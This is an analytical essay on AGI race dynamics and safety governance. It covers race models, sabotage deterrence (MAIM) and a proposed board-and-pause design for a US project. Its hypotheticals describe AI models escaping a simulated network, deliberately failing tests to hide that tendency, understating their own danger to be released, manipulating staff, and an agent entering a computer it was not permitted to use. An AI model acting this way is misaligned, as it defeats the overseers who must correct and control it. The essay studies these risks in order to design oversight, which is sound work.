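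The coalition might never get that far. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Leicht said that probably no treasury in the world would happily pay its share, because the project has no clear customers and is vulnerable to both voters and American coercion. He also expects the price to rise by about $100 billion for every six months of delay, according to a summary of the interview, *Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything*. In *The Future’s Not Set*, guywj accepts Leicht's premises for the sake of argument but recommends an easier first step, in which the allies pool their control over essential parts of the supply chain and use it to demand access to American models. This would be cheaper and would not create another frontier developer, but the allies would depend on whatever safety provisions the Americans had chosen. *“Middle Power Leverage” is Vassalage with Better Branding*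 (Caffarra, 2026) argues that closer integration with American companies, which Leicht favours in a later essay, would lead to further capture.

The 80,000 Hours interviewer also asked why the allies should not settle for a model a few months behind the best. Leicht answered that, if the frontier matters as much as the project assumes, a rival with a reliable lead of four to twelve months could turn it into a lasting advantage. The same reasoning makes a safety pause very hard to justify. Aschenbrenner imagined an American project with a lead it could use to be more cautious, but a coalition of middle powers would start behind. A four-month halt to investigate a model would open the gap that its members had paid $500 billion to close.

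## The 2025 argument over whether a race defeats a project's safety provisions

Suppose a government project is trying to build AGI before a rival does. It reserves a fifth of its compute for alignment and gives a board the power to halt training. Chips that run alignment experiments cannot also make the system more capable, and the rival keeps working during a halt. If the project's leaders would ignore these provisions to avoid losing the race, even a well-drafted plan offers little protection.

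After the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission called for a race to AGI in November 2024, two papers argued that such a race would defeat its own purpose. "The Manhattan Trap" proposed verified restraint as the alternative, and "Superintelligence Strategy" predicted that rivals would sabotage any project that seemed about to win. In 2013, Oxford researchers had already modeled mathematically why competitors neglect safety, in "Racing to the Precipice".

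### Why competing teams cut safety

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the precipice*, imagined several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. The race works as follows:

- Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum called µ, with every value equally likely.
- Each team chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety).
- A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins.
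- The winner's safety level is also its chance of success. A winner with a safety level of 0.7 has a 30% chance of causing a disaster.
- Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If another team succeeds, the losers get 1 minus their "enmity", which runs from 0 to 1. At an enmity of 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

The model then looks for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing its own choice alone.

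Suppose two teams have an enmity of 1 and a µ of 1, and neither knows how capable it or its rival is. Both start at 80% safety, so each has an even chance of winning. Winning is worth 0.8 and losing is worth nothing. If one team cuts its safety by a percentage point, its chance of winning rises to about 51%, a gain of about 0.008. It is also slightly less safe in the half of cases where it would have won anyway, a loss of 0.005. The team therefore benefits from the cut, and its rival has the same incentive. Both keep cutting until the gain equals the loss, at 50% safety. The chance of disaster is then 50%, although each team would have preferred both to stay at 80%.

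If the teams know each other's capabilities, the average chance of disaster rises to 67%. The leader then knows the highest level of safety it can choose and still stay ahead, which is its lead divided by its enmity. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, that level is only 20%. If the leader were any more careful, the runner-up would be able and willing to overtake it by taking more risk. Halving the enmity would raise the level to 40%. This is a formal version of Aschenbrenner's claim that a lead gives a project time for safety.

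The numbers depend heavily on µ, which measures how much skill matters compared with cutting corners on safety. If µ is 2 instead of 1, two teams that know nothing about their capabilities choose complete safety and the risk disappears. If they know each other's capabilities, the risk falls to about 42%. Armstrong and colleagues do not estimate µ for AI, so their model cannot be used to calculate the actual probability of disaster. The model also assumes that the first AI decides everything, that less caution always means more speed, and that every team knows how much risk each cut adds. Real managers would have to guess at that risk, and an optimistic manager would probably cut more than the model predicts.

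### What a binding rule would change

In the model, every team chooses its safety level freely. An alignment provision would remove some of that freedom. If a law holds one of the two teams in the worked case to 80% safety, and its rival knows this, the rival doesn't have to cut safety as far to compete. The rival's best choice is about 69% safety, which gives it a 61% chance of winning, and the overall chance of disaster falls from 50% to about 27%. The team under the law wins less often, but its expected payoff rises from 0.25 to 0.31 because its wins are much safer.

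So a safety rule can be useful even if a rival lacks one. However, once the rival had settled at 69%, the first team would gain by secretly dropping to about 61%. A rival that suspected this would not relax in the first place. A promise that a project director can withdraw is therefore worth much less than a rule that the director cannot change and outsiders can check.

The result is less encouraging if capabilities are public. A leader with an advantage of 0.2 that must maintain 80% safety would lose to a runner-up with just under 60% safety. The chance of disaster would still halve, from 80% to 40%, but a government that had started the project to win would have a strong reason to repeal the rule before it lost.

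### The premises that make a race dangerous

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) examine what else follows from the beliefs that would motivate the United States to race. They do not try to settle whether superintelligence is near or hard to control.

One belief is that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, enough to overcome even a nuclear-armed enemy. This advantage would require a very sudden leap in ability, because gradual progress would give other states time to catch up or interfere. The system would also have to undermine nuclear deterrence, for example by letting the state destroy a rival's missiles before the rival could launch them in retaliation.

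The other belief is that states are rational, understand what superintelligence could do, and care about survival more than expansion. A state that did not understand the stakes would not be racing, so nobody would need to beat it.

If both beliefs are true, a rival should see an American project as a threat to its existence. It would not dare to start an all-out nuclear war, but it might think it could get away with a limited attack on data centres or chip factories. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways to avoid such an attack. The rival might not understand the threat, but then there would be no race. The project might stay secret, but that is unlikely given the electricity, buildings and researchers it would need. Or the rival might hold back because it expects to win, an expectation it would have only in a very close race.

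This last case matters most for alignment provisions because a project in a close race has no time to spare for safety work, while a project with a comfortable lead gives its rival the strongest reason to attack. If Aschenbrenner's project stopped for six months to check its alignment methods, a rival would have six more months to attack. The United States could perhaps deter an attack by threatening to retaliate, but the project's time for safety work would then depend on the rival taking that threat seriously.

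Spying creates a similar problem. Theft of the model's weights would erase the lead, but security good enough to prevent it would give rivals more reason to use force. Concentrating the work at one secure site would also give them a single target.

Katzke and Futerman also argue that anyone who believes AGI would bring a decisive military advantage should consider loss of control more likely, and worse, than someone who does not. They take no position on how likely it is. A system that could defeat the world's armies would be a mortal danger to its makers if it stopped obeying them. The sudden leap in capability that would give it a military advantage would also leave the least time to develop new control methods, and methods that worked on a weaker system might fail on a much stronger one. A race adds pressure to move people and compute from work on control to work on capability.

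Critics of a race also warn that the few people in charge of an obedient superintelligence could overpower everyone else in their own country, which would make a coup much easier. Even if nobody planned a coup, a race encourages speed and secrecy, which would leave the public and its representatives little chance to examine the system or its managers.

### Trust, and how much of it restraint needs

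Katzke and Futerman argue that the race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma, in which each state would hold back if it expected the other to, and would race only if it expected the other to race. Rivalries of this kind often look like a prisoner's dilemma, in which each state does better by racing whatever the other does. The table gives Katzke and Futerman's illustrative payoffs for one state.

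| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| State holds back | 10 | 0 |
| State races | 2 | 1 |

(Their printed table appears to swap the 0 and the 2, at least in the usual order of rows and columns, but their text makes the intended values clear.)

With these numbers, a state should hold back if it sees more than a one in nine chance that its rival will too, which is why they think verification could work even if it were far from perfect. But the threshold is low because mutual restraint is worth 10 and racing alone only 2. If mutual restraint were worth 3, the state would need to be more than 50% confident. If racing alone were worth 12, the state would race even if it were certain that its rival would not, and the situation would be a prisoner's dilemma after all.

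The argument therefore depends mainly on how much a state would gain by racing alone. Katzke and Futerman think it would gain little, because of the three dangers and because they assume that states want to survive more than to dominate. A president who trusted the project's alignment team and did not expect an attack might think the gain much larger. Katzke and Futerman's case is stronger against people who want to race out of fear than against people who want supremacy.

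One of their own examples shows how fear can still lead to a race. The United States thinks there is a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence. It also thinks there is a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States does not, which it considers equally bad. It therefore builds, even though this puts humanity at risk. If inspections reduced the 20% chance to below 10%, the United States would choose not to build.

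Verification is risky because inspectors may see things a state needs to hide. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, whose work Katzke and Futerman rely on, consider this the main reason arms control is so rare. Arms control works best when the military form of a technology is easy to tell apart from the civilian form and the technology is not yet widely used in the economy. AI in general meets neither condition, but a superintelligence project might meet both, because it would need the largest data centres, which satellites can see, and nobody would yet depend on its product. States could keep these data centres separate from the computers that run military AI, so that inspectors would learn little else. Whistleblowers, outside auditors and controls built into chips could add further checks.

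In the worked case of the 2013 model, teams took more risk when they knew each other's capabilities. An inspection that revealed only how far ahead a rival was could therefore make both sides less careful. To build trust, inspectors would have to show that the rival was holding back or keeping to its safety rules.

### Sabotage instead of a treaty

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, co-founder of the data company Scale AI, expect rivals to stop a dangerous project by force or stealth, without waiting for a treaty. The three call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction that deterred nuclear war. Any state that tried to dominate the others through AI could expect them to disable its project before it was finished.

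They describe a ladder of increasingly drastic measures:

1. Spies read the project's messages and learn what to target.
2. Insiders or hackers secretly damage the training data, the model's weights or the chips.
3. Open cyberattacks disable cooling systems or power stations.
4. Missiles or bombs hit the data centres.
5. The rival threatens targets that have nothing to do with AI.

They argue that defence would be difficult. An underground data centre could take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one, and total spending might reach several hundred billion dollars. The centre would still be exposed to hackers and disloyal staff, and a rival could attack it during construction.

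Hendrycks and colleagues criticise the commission's 2024 recommendation by describing a desert compound that satellites could easily find, with many Chinese citizens on its staff, and asking why China would wait quietly while it was built. This scenario is partly their own, since the commission had not called for a new laboratory. But a network of company data centres under government contract would also be visible from space.

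They argue that safety work would slow a project in a race. Research on control methods, tests by people trying to break the model, and checks on whether it can escape all use compute that could speed up development. Human review of the research AI systems do is the last safeguard, and it slows that research to human speed. They fear that officials in a race would accept a 10% or greater chance of losing control, when the limit should be closer to the three in a million they attribute to Arthur Compton. They think a state that let AI systems take over AI research completely and at full speed would probably lose control, even with today's best safeguards.

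In practice, MAIM would give a foreign government the authority to stop the project. That government would be independent of the project's managers and have a strong motive to act, but it would not need to publish its evidence or explain what the project must fix before restarting. Good alignment work would not protect the project, because on this theory rivals fear an obedient superintelligence as well as a disobedient one. Covert sabotage might also make the system less safe, since it could damage the safeguards. If a model began to behave strangely, its developers would have to work out whether training had gone wrong by itself or someone had tampered with it.

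### What they would fund

Instead of a crash project, Hendrycks and colleagues want countries to fund domestic chip factories, because a Chinese invasion of Taiwan could cut off the West's supply of advanced chips. They also want countries to secure their supply of military drones, expand their ability to launch cyberattacks on rival AI projects, and hire more officers to enforce export controls. Chips would report their location so that governments could stop smugglers from supplying terrorists.

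They would protect model weights against terrorists and ideologically motivated staff, but not against the most capable states. Security strong enough to stop those states, they argue, could take years and would drive away many of the foreign researchers on whom American companies depend. They disagree sharply with Aschenbrenner, who considered such security essential to keeping a lead. If they are right about the delay and the loss of researchers, an American project could not count on a secure lead that would give it time for safety work.

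*Superintelligence Strategy* also proposes that governments test whether a model's safeguards can stop people from using it to make weapons, and that developers share legal responsibility for serious misuse. Eventually, in calmer times, several countries might supervise a slow, risk-averse attempt to build superintelligence. MAIM is meant to gain time for that attempt, but deterrence does not itself ensure that anyone would use the time for alignment research.

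### Whether rivals would know when to act

Sabotage can deter only if each side knows roughly what the other is doing. According to AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, a state might miss a real advance until it was too late, or mistake ordinary work for a bid for dominance and attack needlessly. Better secrecy makes both errors more likely, and a false alarm could start the war that deterrence was supposed to prevent.

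The two kinds of project may be hard to tell apart. Hendrycks and colleagues write that powerful companies are already financing several "AI Manhattan Projects" aimed at superintelligence. The same data centre can train such a system and run a popular chatbot. This is also a problem for the treaty that Katzke and Futerman want, because satellites can show a data centre's size but not what system is being trained there.

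Both papers assume an enormous, power-hungry facility that is easy to find. If developers learned to train a superintelligence across many smaller sites, or with far less compute, inspectors would be more likely to overlook the work and saboteurs would have more to destroy. Katzke and Futerman concede in a footnote that this would make control harder. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI inspectors could examine code on site and report only whether it breaks the rules, which might still work when AI needs less centralised computing. They admit that this is speculative.

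They reply that states could use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections instead of relying on spies. That is plausible, but it makes their scheme more like a treaty. Two governments that trust each other's inspectors enough to call off an attack could probably also agree to limit training.

In the RAND Corporation commentary *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) assessed MAIM within days of its publication. Mazarr and Mueller have since worked on alternatives. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr favors mutual restraint, assurances and resilience over threats of preventive war. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose strengthening the AI industry so that conflict could not easily disrupt it.

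Resilience has a military purpose, but it could also help with alignment. A country that can survive a rival's success has less to fear from coming second, which corresponds to lower enmity in the 2013 model. In the worked case, with two teams that know each other's capabilities, halving the enmity reduces the average chance of disaster from 67% to 42%. This reduction doesn't require an inspection, an attack or a bigger lead. However, resilience might not help against a superintelligence that gave its owner complete dominance.

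### The case for a lead and a single project

People who favour a national project can accept much of this and still argue that it would be safer than the alternative, in which several American companies would race each other as well as China. In the 2013 model, when teams know nothing about their capabilities, three teams face a 67% chance of disaster under the earlier assumptions. If two of them merge, the chance falls to 50%. The merged team has no extra capability in this calculation, so the whole benefit comes from having one fewer competitor.

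Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) agrees that a merger would probably reduce racing among Western developers, but argues that the benefit may be small. Teams inside one project can also compete, and regulators could restrain separate companies, for example by requiring approval before they train a much more capable model. A merger would also remove much of the safety benefit that competition sometimes brings, since companies look for faults in each other's systems, publish safety research to appear more responsible, and may win customers if buyers can recognise a safer product.

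A merger might also increase the US lead over China by pooling American compute. The United States could use the extra time for safety work between human-level AI and superintelligence, when Forethought considers such work especially valuable. Stronger security would help too, because the risk of theft reduces the lead a project can count on.

Each of these gains could disappear. China might merge its own projects in response, try harder to steal the weights, or blockade Taiwan. Bureaucracy and the loss of competing ideas might slow the American project. Even if the lead grew, the government might be less willing to use it. A president who had told the public that the project must beat China would find it politically harder to stop at the crucial moment. Pause protocols agreed in advance, which appear in a 2025 design for a US project, might make stopping easier. Forethought doubts that a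 merger would greatly reduce the risk of AI taking over, but calls its conclusions very uncertain.

The model gives a fair account of the case for a lead, but it assumes that a leader cares only about succeeding and avoiding disaster, and so uses its whole lead for safety. A real government would also want weapons sooner, economic growth and political credit, and might use its lead for those.

### What rests on evidence

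Both papers assume some version of the untested belief that superintelligence would bring decisive military advantage. If it is wrong, a country could lose the race and remain secure, so an American project would have less reason to cut safety and its rivals less reason to attack. The payoffs that make superintelligence a trust dilemma are also illustrative. A mathematical model from RAND likewise starts from a trade-off between the perceived benefit of being first and the perceived risks. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses another model to argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium. Such models help identify which beliefs matter but cannot establish whether they are true.

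The evidence that rivals would interfere is better, but mixed. Soviet spies penetrated the Manhattan Project, and the Stuxnet computer worm damaged Iran's nuclear facilities. In an AI war game that Katzke and Futerman cite, players who fell behind regularly turned to military conflict, though players in a game risk much less than governments do. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to become a war. But apart from spying, the Soviet Union responded to the American bomb project by building its own bomb. The United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, yet China tested a bomb in 1964. These cases support the prediction of espionage much better than the prediction that a rival would always stop a project in time.

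There is little evidence on the original question of whether leaders would use safety provisions that slow them down. The closest case from AI is probably OpenAI's broken promise of compute to its Superalignment team, though a company's managers can break a promise more easily than a law. The Manhattan Project is a suggestive case of a project that continued after its original race had ended. It began largely out of fear that Germany would build the bomb first, but the Americans tested their bomb about ten weeks after Germany surrendered in May 1945. By then they were no longer racing anyone to the bomb, though the war with Japan gave them other reasons to continue.

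## A 2025 design for safety features in a centralised US project

Leaders under pressure to win a race may find it easier to accept a pause if they agreed beforehand on who may call it and what would end it. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) drafted rules for such pauses in more detail than earlier proposals had. She drew on semi-structured interviews with experts in AI safety and governance. The paper does not give the number of interviews or report them separately, so readers can't tell whether the experts agreed on a recommendation or only one of them suggested it.

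In Hastings-Woodhouse's scenario, the US government has moved all AGI development into a single project under its direct control. It might have used the Defense Production Act, which lets the president compel companies to accept contracts for national defence and control the distribution of essential supplies. A government that claimed most of the advanced chips could in effect end large training runs elsewhere without nationalising any companies, though people dispute whether the Act would allow this without Congress or the courts. Hastings-Woodhouse asks how to limit the damage if centralisation happens, and takes no position on whether it is likely or wise.

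### The priorities

The paper announces four priorities but describes only three. The first is to find out how hard alignment is. The project would track known problems, such as deception and reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing the intended task. If one method kept reducing these problems as models grew, that would be evidence that alignment is fairly easy, whereas needing a new fix for every new model would be evidence that it is hard.

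The second priority is to keep the option of stopping. Hastings-Woodhouse agrees that the United States should prevent autocratic states from dominating the world through AI, but she wants the project's leaders to keep in mind that racing to AGI may not achieve this.

The third is to plan from the start for what follows AGI. The leaders would need a way to use a decisive advantage without violence, without taking away other countries' sovereignty and without provoking an attack. She thinks this may be impossible and that, if it is, the project should turn to diplomacy.

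She proposes seven features to serve these aims: reporting rules, emergency pauses, a board, audit and risk monitoring, a verification project, a geopolitics division and a plan for automated research.

### How a warning would reach the top

Technical teams would have to report to the project's leaders regularly, for example every quarter. They would also have to report whenever effective compute had grown by a set factor, and whenever a model showed a capability on a prepared list. Effective compute counts improvements in training methods as well as extra chips, so it tracks a model's ability more closely than raw computing power does.

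The number of reports depends heavily on the factor chosen. When Hastings-Woodhouse wrote, OpenAI's safety policy called for new tests at every doubling of effective compute, Anthropic's at every fourfold increase and Google DeepMind's at every sixfold increase. Over a hundredfold increase in effective compute, these rules would produce six, three and two reports respectively.

The list of capabilities is meant to catch new abilities, which sometimes appear without warning between those reports. It works only if somebody runs the right test, so the rules would have to name a test for each capability. The threshold for a report would be well below the threshold for a halt, which would give the project time to prepare.

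Reports would go to the board, named officials in the executive branch, the internal audit team and the risk monitoring team. A manager could not easily suppress an unwelcome result, because several people outside the chain of command would also receive it.

The paper's model for urgent news is CRITIC, a system that American intelligence agencies set up for information that might need the president's immediate attention. A study of reporting around the Turkish-Syrian crisis of 1957 had found that such messages took an average of nine and a half hours to get from the field to intelligence users in Washington, and often more than a day to reach the White House. Tidwell, in *Notes on the Critic System*, a secret article that the CIA later released, dates the system to 21 July 1958. Within a few months the average had fallen to about an hour and a half, and after a year it was an hour or less.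 Few messages met the target of close to ten minutes.

Under CRITIC, officials listed categories of information, and anyone in the field with information in one of them marked the message CRITIC. The message then went to all the main agencies at once, and intelligence staff in Washington decided whether to pass it to the White House. In an AGI project, engineers would mark the messages, and the National Security Agency could run the network and deliver each one to the president and the relevant teams at the same time. Hastings-Woodhouse also suggests regular drills, like those in which the State Department tries to deliver a CRITIC message in under ten minutes.

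Tidwell also describes early faults. Some messages were far too long for equipment that sent 60 or 100 words a minute. One reporter addressed a message to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, which got the general out of bed and delayed delivery to everyone else until he could release it. Some headquarters staff expected every message to be momentous, although many were fragments that became important only in combination. An AI project would have the same difficulty. One engineer might notice a model scoring oddly low on a test, while another sees it request access it doesn't need. Neither observation is alarming alone, so someone has to receive both reports.

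### Dissent that requires an answer

Some safety concerns develop slowly, such as a researcher's growing doubt about a training method. Several US agencies have dissent channels for such concerns, but many only ensure that leaders hear the complaint. Hastings-Woodhouse wants a channel that must resolve the complaint. Her example is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American nuclear power plants. At the NRC, a panel of three reviews the dispute, and the employee can appeal. The panelists are ideally people with relevant expertise from outside the employee's chain of command. In the AGI project, members of the audit team could sit on the panel, and a representative could argue the case so that the dissenter stays anonymous.

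The channel would have to be open to contractors, who might do much of the research. Existing law protects contractors who report "a substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety. A researcher who thinks a model has a 5% chance of escaping control might be unable to prove that the danger is substantial and specific. The paper therefore favours protecting anyone who reasonably believes that speaking up would make a catastrophe less likely.

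### Who could stop a training run

Any member of the technical staff, however junior, could have a training run halted immediately. The request would go to a single point of contact, and senior staff would take turns in this role. While on duty, this person would not interact with the model, in case it had learned to manipulate people. The staff who requested the halt would have to justify it in writing to the audit and risk monitoring teams within the hour. If the threat looked credible, the matter would go to the board and a senior official within several more hours. Longer pauses would need more senior approval, and the board would make the final decision.

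Toyota has a similar rule in its factories, where anyone on the production line can pull a cord that stops it. A spy could use the power to pause the run to sabotage the project, and nervous staff could use it too often. But false alarms would cause little delay if each ended within an hour. If 1,000 people had this power and each used it wrongly once every ten years, the run would lose about 100 hours a year, or just over 1% of its time. For a project still worried about sabotage, Hastings-Woodhouse offers a weaker version, in which staff can only request a pause and the audit or risk monitoring team must review the request quickly. Nobody knows how suddenly a model could escape control, so this review might be too slow.

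The president could also order an immediate halt, for instance during a diplomatic crisis that the engineers know nothing about. The data centres would be air-gapped, which rules out a remote switch, so the order would go through the same point of contact. Every emergency halt would therefore depend on one officer. The paper does not provide for that officer being unreachable or refusing, so the project would need at least a deputy with the same authority.

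### What a safety case must show

Apart from emergencies, development would stop at set checkpoints until the board voted by a supermajority to continue. The paper suggests four:

- before pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a very large body of data
- after pre-training and before post-training, in which developers improve the model in particular areas and add safety measures
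- before the project uses the model internally, for example to speed up its own research
- before the model gets access to further systems, data or compute

At each checkpoint, the technical teams would have to present a safety case showing that the risk of continuing is below a limit the board has set. The limit could be stricter for irreversible loss of control than for other harms. The case would also need an emergency plan for dangers that emerge once the model is in use. Hastings-Woodhouse compares this to the NRC's requirement that reactor designs show a large core meltdown would happen less than once in 10,000 years.

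A model may recognise that it is being tested, so good test results would not be enough. Stronger evidence might come from interpretability research or a mathematical proof. The model does not exist yet at the first checkpoint, so the case would have to rest on smaller models and predictions about how the larger one will differ.

Those who want to continue must show that the system is safe. If they can't because nobody understands it well enough, the project stops, even if nobody has shown that the system is dangerous. Hastings-Woodhouse concedes that researchers cannot yet write a full safety case for models much more advanced than today's. She concludes that pauses are likely and that a project following her rules would reach AGI later. A government that founded the project to win a race would probably find this the hardest part of the design to accept.

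### A board with the power to refuse

The board would consist of civilians with enough technical knowledge to judge a safety case. An act of Congress would give it the power to approve or forbid mainly the training of large models at a new level of compute and the use of finished models for particular kinds of research. It could impose reporting duties and would have the same access to data centres, information and staff as contractors on site. Reversible decisions would need a simple majority.

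The paper borrows its appointment process from the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB), which oversees safety at the sites of the American nuclear weapons programme. The president nominates up to five experts, the Senate confirms them, and no more than three may belong to the same party. The National Academy of Sciences keeps a list of qualified people. But the DNFSB can only make recommendations, which the Department of Energy must answer and may reject. Hastings-Woodhouse wants the AGI board's decisions to bind the project, more like those of the NRC's commissioners.

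Deciding who counts as an expert would be harder. A publication record in machine learning is a poor guide, because most of the 111 AI experts in one survey had not heard of basic concepts in catastrophic risk. Many people with practical experience would already be working for the project. The paper suggests recruiting board members from independent research organisations such as METR and Redwood Research, from the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and from people who have tested military technology.

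The board would judge only technical safety. It could halt a model but would have no say in how to negotiate with China afterwards. This limit is meant to keep five unelected people from acquiring too much power. Hastings-Woodhouse admits that the line is blurred, since members who fear that a rival is ahead may accept more risk without noticing.

### Auditors and risk estimates

Two smaller bodies inside the project would supply the board with evidence. The internal audit team would check that staff follow the safety rules and try to show that the rules don't work. It is modelled on a group at Anthropic that looks for ways the company's own alignment methods could fail. The paper suggests giving the job to a special inspector general, like the one Congress created to examine reconstruction spending in Afghanistan, because the government's ordinary auditors lack the technical expertise.

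The risk monitoring team would estimate the probability of each kind of catastrophe at every checkpoint and forecast the risk several steps ahead, but it would not decide how to respond. A 1983 National Research Council report on chemical hazards recommended keeping the estimate of a risk distinct from the judgment about whether to accept it. The report did not recommend separate staff for the two tasks, because they might communicate badly. Hastings-Woodhouse still wants separate staff, because people who hope to continue may convince themselves that the risk is low. She would hold weekly meetings so that the teams communicate.

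Nobody has an established method for making these estimates. The paper suggests the team might use the project's own models as forecasters, with the board's permission. That would be reasonable for many questions but risky for this one, because a model with the goal of being released could understate the danger it poses.

### Rivals, inspections and automated researchers

The geopolitics division would track foreign progress towards AGI, particularly China's. It would be separate from the teams that build AGI, who might exaggerate a rival's progress to justify moving faster. It would also prepare plans for five crises: an American pause, a threat of war, a Chinese AGI, the theft of a model's weights and an attempted coup from inside the project. Hastings-Woodhouse wants the plans to be about as detailed as the American Cold War plan for nuclear war.

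A lasting pause would probably need an agreement with China, and that agreement would need inspections. Nuclear inspectors can measure how far a plant has enriched its uranium, but a forbidden training run leaves no comparable physical trace in a data centre. A verification project, perhaps at one of the Department of Energy's national laboratories, would therefore develop chips that enforce agreed limits. One type would run only with a valid licence, and another would not work in a large cluster. Because this work reveals little about AI models, the staff would need less strict clearances and could cooperate with other countries. The United States and the Soviet Union cooperated in a similar way in 1988, when they jointly tested ways to detect each other's underground nuclear explosions.

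Timing is the main problem. Supporters of one flexible design think 18 months or so of concentrated work could produce convincing prototypes, while RAND expected such chips to take several years to develop and deploy. A project that had to pause in its first year would have to rely on older methods, such as satellite images, power monitoring and site visits.

The last feature limits how much the project may use AI systems to do its own research. The board would approve a plan for how much authority these systems can have and which safety problems they should work on. If automation made development 30 times faster, people might need at least 30 times as many hours to review each month's work. Hastings-Woodhouse therefore wants a hard limit on the speed-up. Aschenbrenner's decade of progress in a year would be a tenfold speed-up, so a project would need about ten times the usual capacity for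 human review before it could allow it.

### A dangerous result in the middle of training

An invented example shows how these parts would fit together. A model is halfway through pre-training, and its effective compute has just doubled, so the rules require a new round of tests. One test gives the model ten chances to escape from a simulated closed network. Two escapes require a report and five require a halt. The model escapes six times, so a halt is required.

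| Time | Step |
|---|---|
| 10:00 | An engineer sees the result and asks the point of contact to halt the run. |
| 10:10 | The run stops. An emergency message goes to the president, the board and the audit and risk monitoring teams. |
| By 11:00 | The engineer's team sends a written justification to the audit and risk monitoring teams. |
| Afternoon | Both teams find the threat credible, and the matter goes to the board and a senior official. |
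| Next day | The board extends the pause and tells the technical teams to prepare a safety case. |

The engineer's manager does not have to approve anything in the first hour. Restarting needs a supermajority, so it is much harder than stopping. If that means four votes on a board of five, two doubtful members can keep the run halted.

The fastest response would be to train the model until it stops escaping. Two weeks later, it might escape in only one of ten attempts. Hastings-Woodhouse warns that such quick fixes can teach a model to deceive. The lower rate could mean that the model no longer tries to escape, or that it has learned to fail the test deliberately. To convince the board, the teams would need other evidence, perhaps from the model's inner workings or from tests that it cannot distinguish from ordinary work. The risk monitoring team would estimate the danger independently, and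 the auditors would look for flaws in the argument. If the evidence remained ambiguous, the run would stay halted.

If the board expected a long halt, the geopolitics division would follow its plan for an American pause. Under that plan, the United States would tell China that it had stopped, ideally share evidence of the dangerous capability, and propose a treaty. Convincing evidence might also help China reproduce the model, so officials would have to decide in advance how much to show.

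### An agent that goes beyond its permitted scope

The reporting rules would work less well in a second hypothetical case. Developers give an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own, a security exercise on a few permitted computers, and it also enters another computer without permission.

Under the calendar rule, this would appear in the next quarterly report, up to three months later. The compute rule would not apply, because the model hasn't grown. The list of capabilities might miss it too, because the exercise was meant to measure skill at breaking into computers, so the agent's score could look like a success. The agent's disregard for a limit is alarming, but it is conduct rather than a capability. The list of capabilities should therefore come with a list of prohibited actions, and a single violation should require an immediate report.

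An alert engineer could still raise the alarm, and the paper's examples of grounds for a halt include a system that tries to break out of its training environment. But the paper describes junior staff as having power over training runs, and this model may have finished training, so the rule should also cover tests and internal use. If nobody at the project reads the agent's activity records, the owner of the other computer may be the first to find out. The paper's channels all begin with project staff, and an outsider would need one as well.

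### Whether a board can bind a president

When Hastings-Woodhouse published her paper in September 2025, the law still protected members of many independent commissions from dismissal without good cause. The U.S. Supreme Court largely ended this protection in *Trump v. Slaughter* on 29 June 2026. President Trump had dismissed Rebecca Slaughter, a member of the Federal Trade Commission, without alleging any of the failings that the law required for dismissal. The court held, by six votes to three, that the Constitution gives executive power to the president alone and that he must be able to dismiss the officials who exercise it for him.

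The ruling directly covers only that commission, but the president can probably now dismiss members of dozens of similar bodies at will, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). On the same day, the court upheld removal protection for Federal Reserve governors because of the Fed's distinct history. It also left open whether members of a body that exercises "no part of the executive power" could be protected. An AGI board that only gave advice might qualify, but one that could forbid a government project to train a model probably would not, especially if its orders bound private contractors. The president could therefore probably dismiss the board's members if it had the authority it needs to be useful.

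Congress could still limit what a president gains by dismissing board members. The Congressional Research Service notes that lawmakers can require Senate confirmation, a quorum and a supermajority for decisions. These rules would be powerful in this design because the project cannot pass a checkpoint without the board's approval. If the law required four votes from a five-seat board and the president dismissed two opponents, the remaining three members could not approve anything until the Senate confirmed at least one replacement. But if the law required only four fifths of the votes cast and set no quorum, those three could let the run continue immediately.

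None of this would stop a determined president with a friendly Senate from filling the board with people willing to approve everything. A president might also claim authority as commander in chief and order the run to continue without approval, and the run might be over before a court ruled. The board would therefore be a strong check on a project director and a moderate one on a president. Overriding it would at least require a president to take a visible step, such as dismissing members or asking the Senate to confirm new ones.

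### Whether secrecy defeats the reviewers

The DNFSB's recent history suggests that vacancies can weaken a board that has good rules on paper. *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2025), a report by Congress's auditor, GAO, describes it as the only federal agency that independently oversees safety at about 100 defence nuclear facilities. The board fell to two members in January 2025 and lost its quorum. *U.S. Weapons Complex Safety Board at Risk* (Shetty, 2025) reported that it had had only one member since 18 October 2025. GAO had warned that a board of one would lose the ability to issue recommendations or hold hearings.

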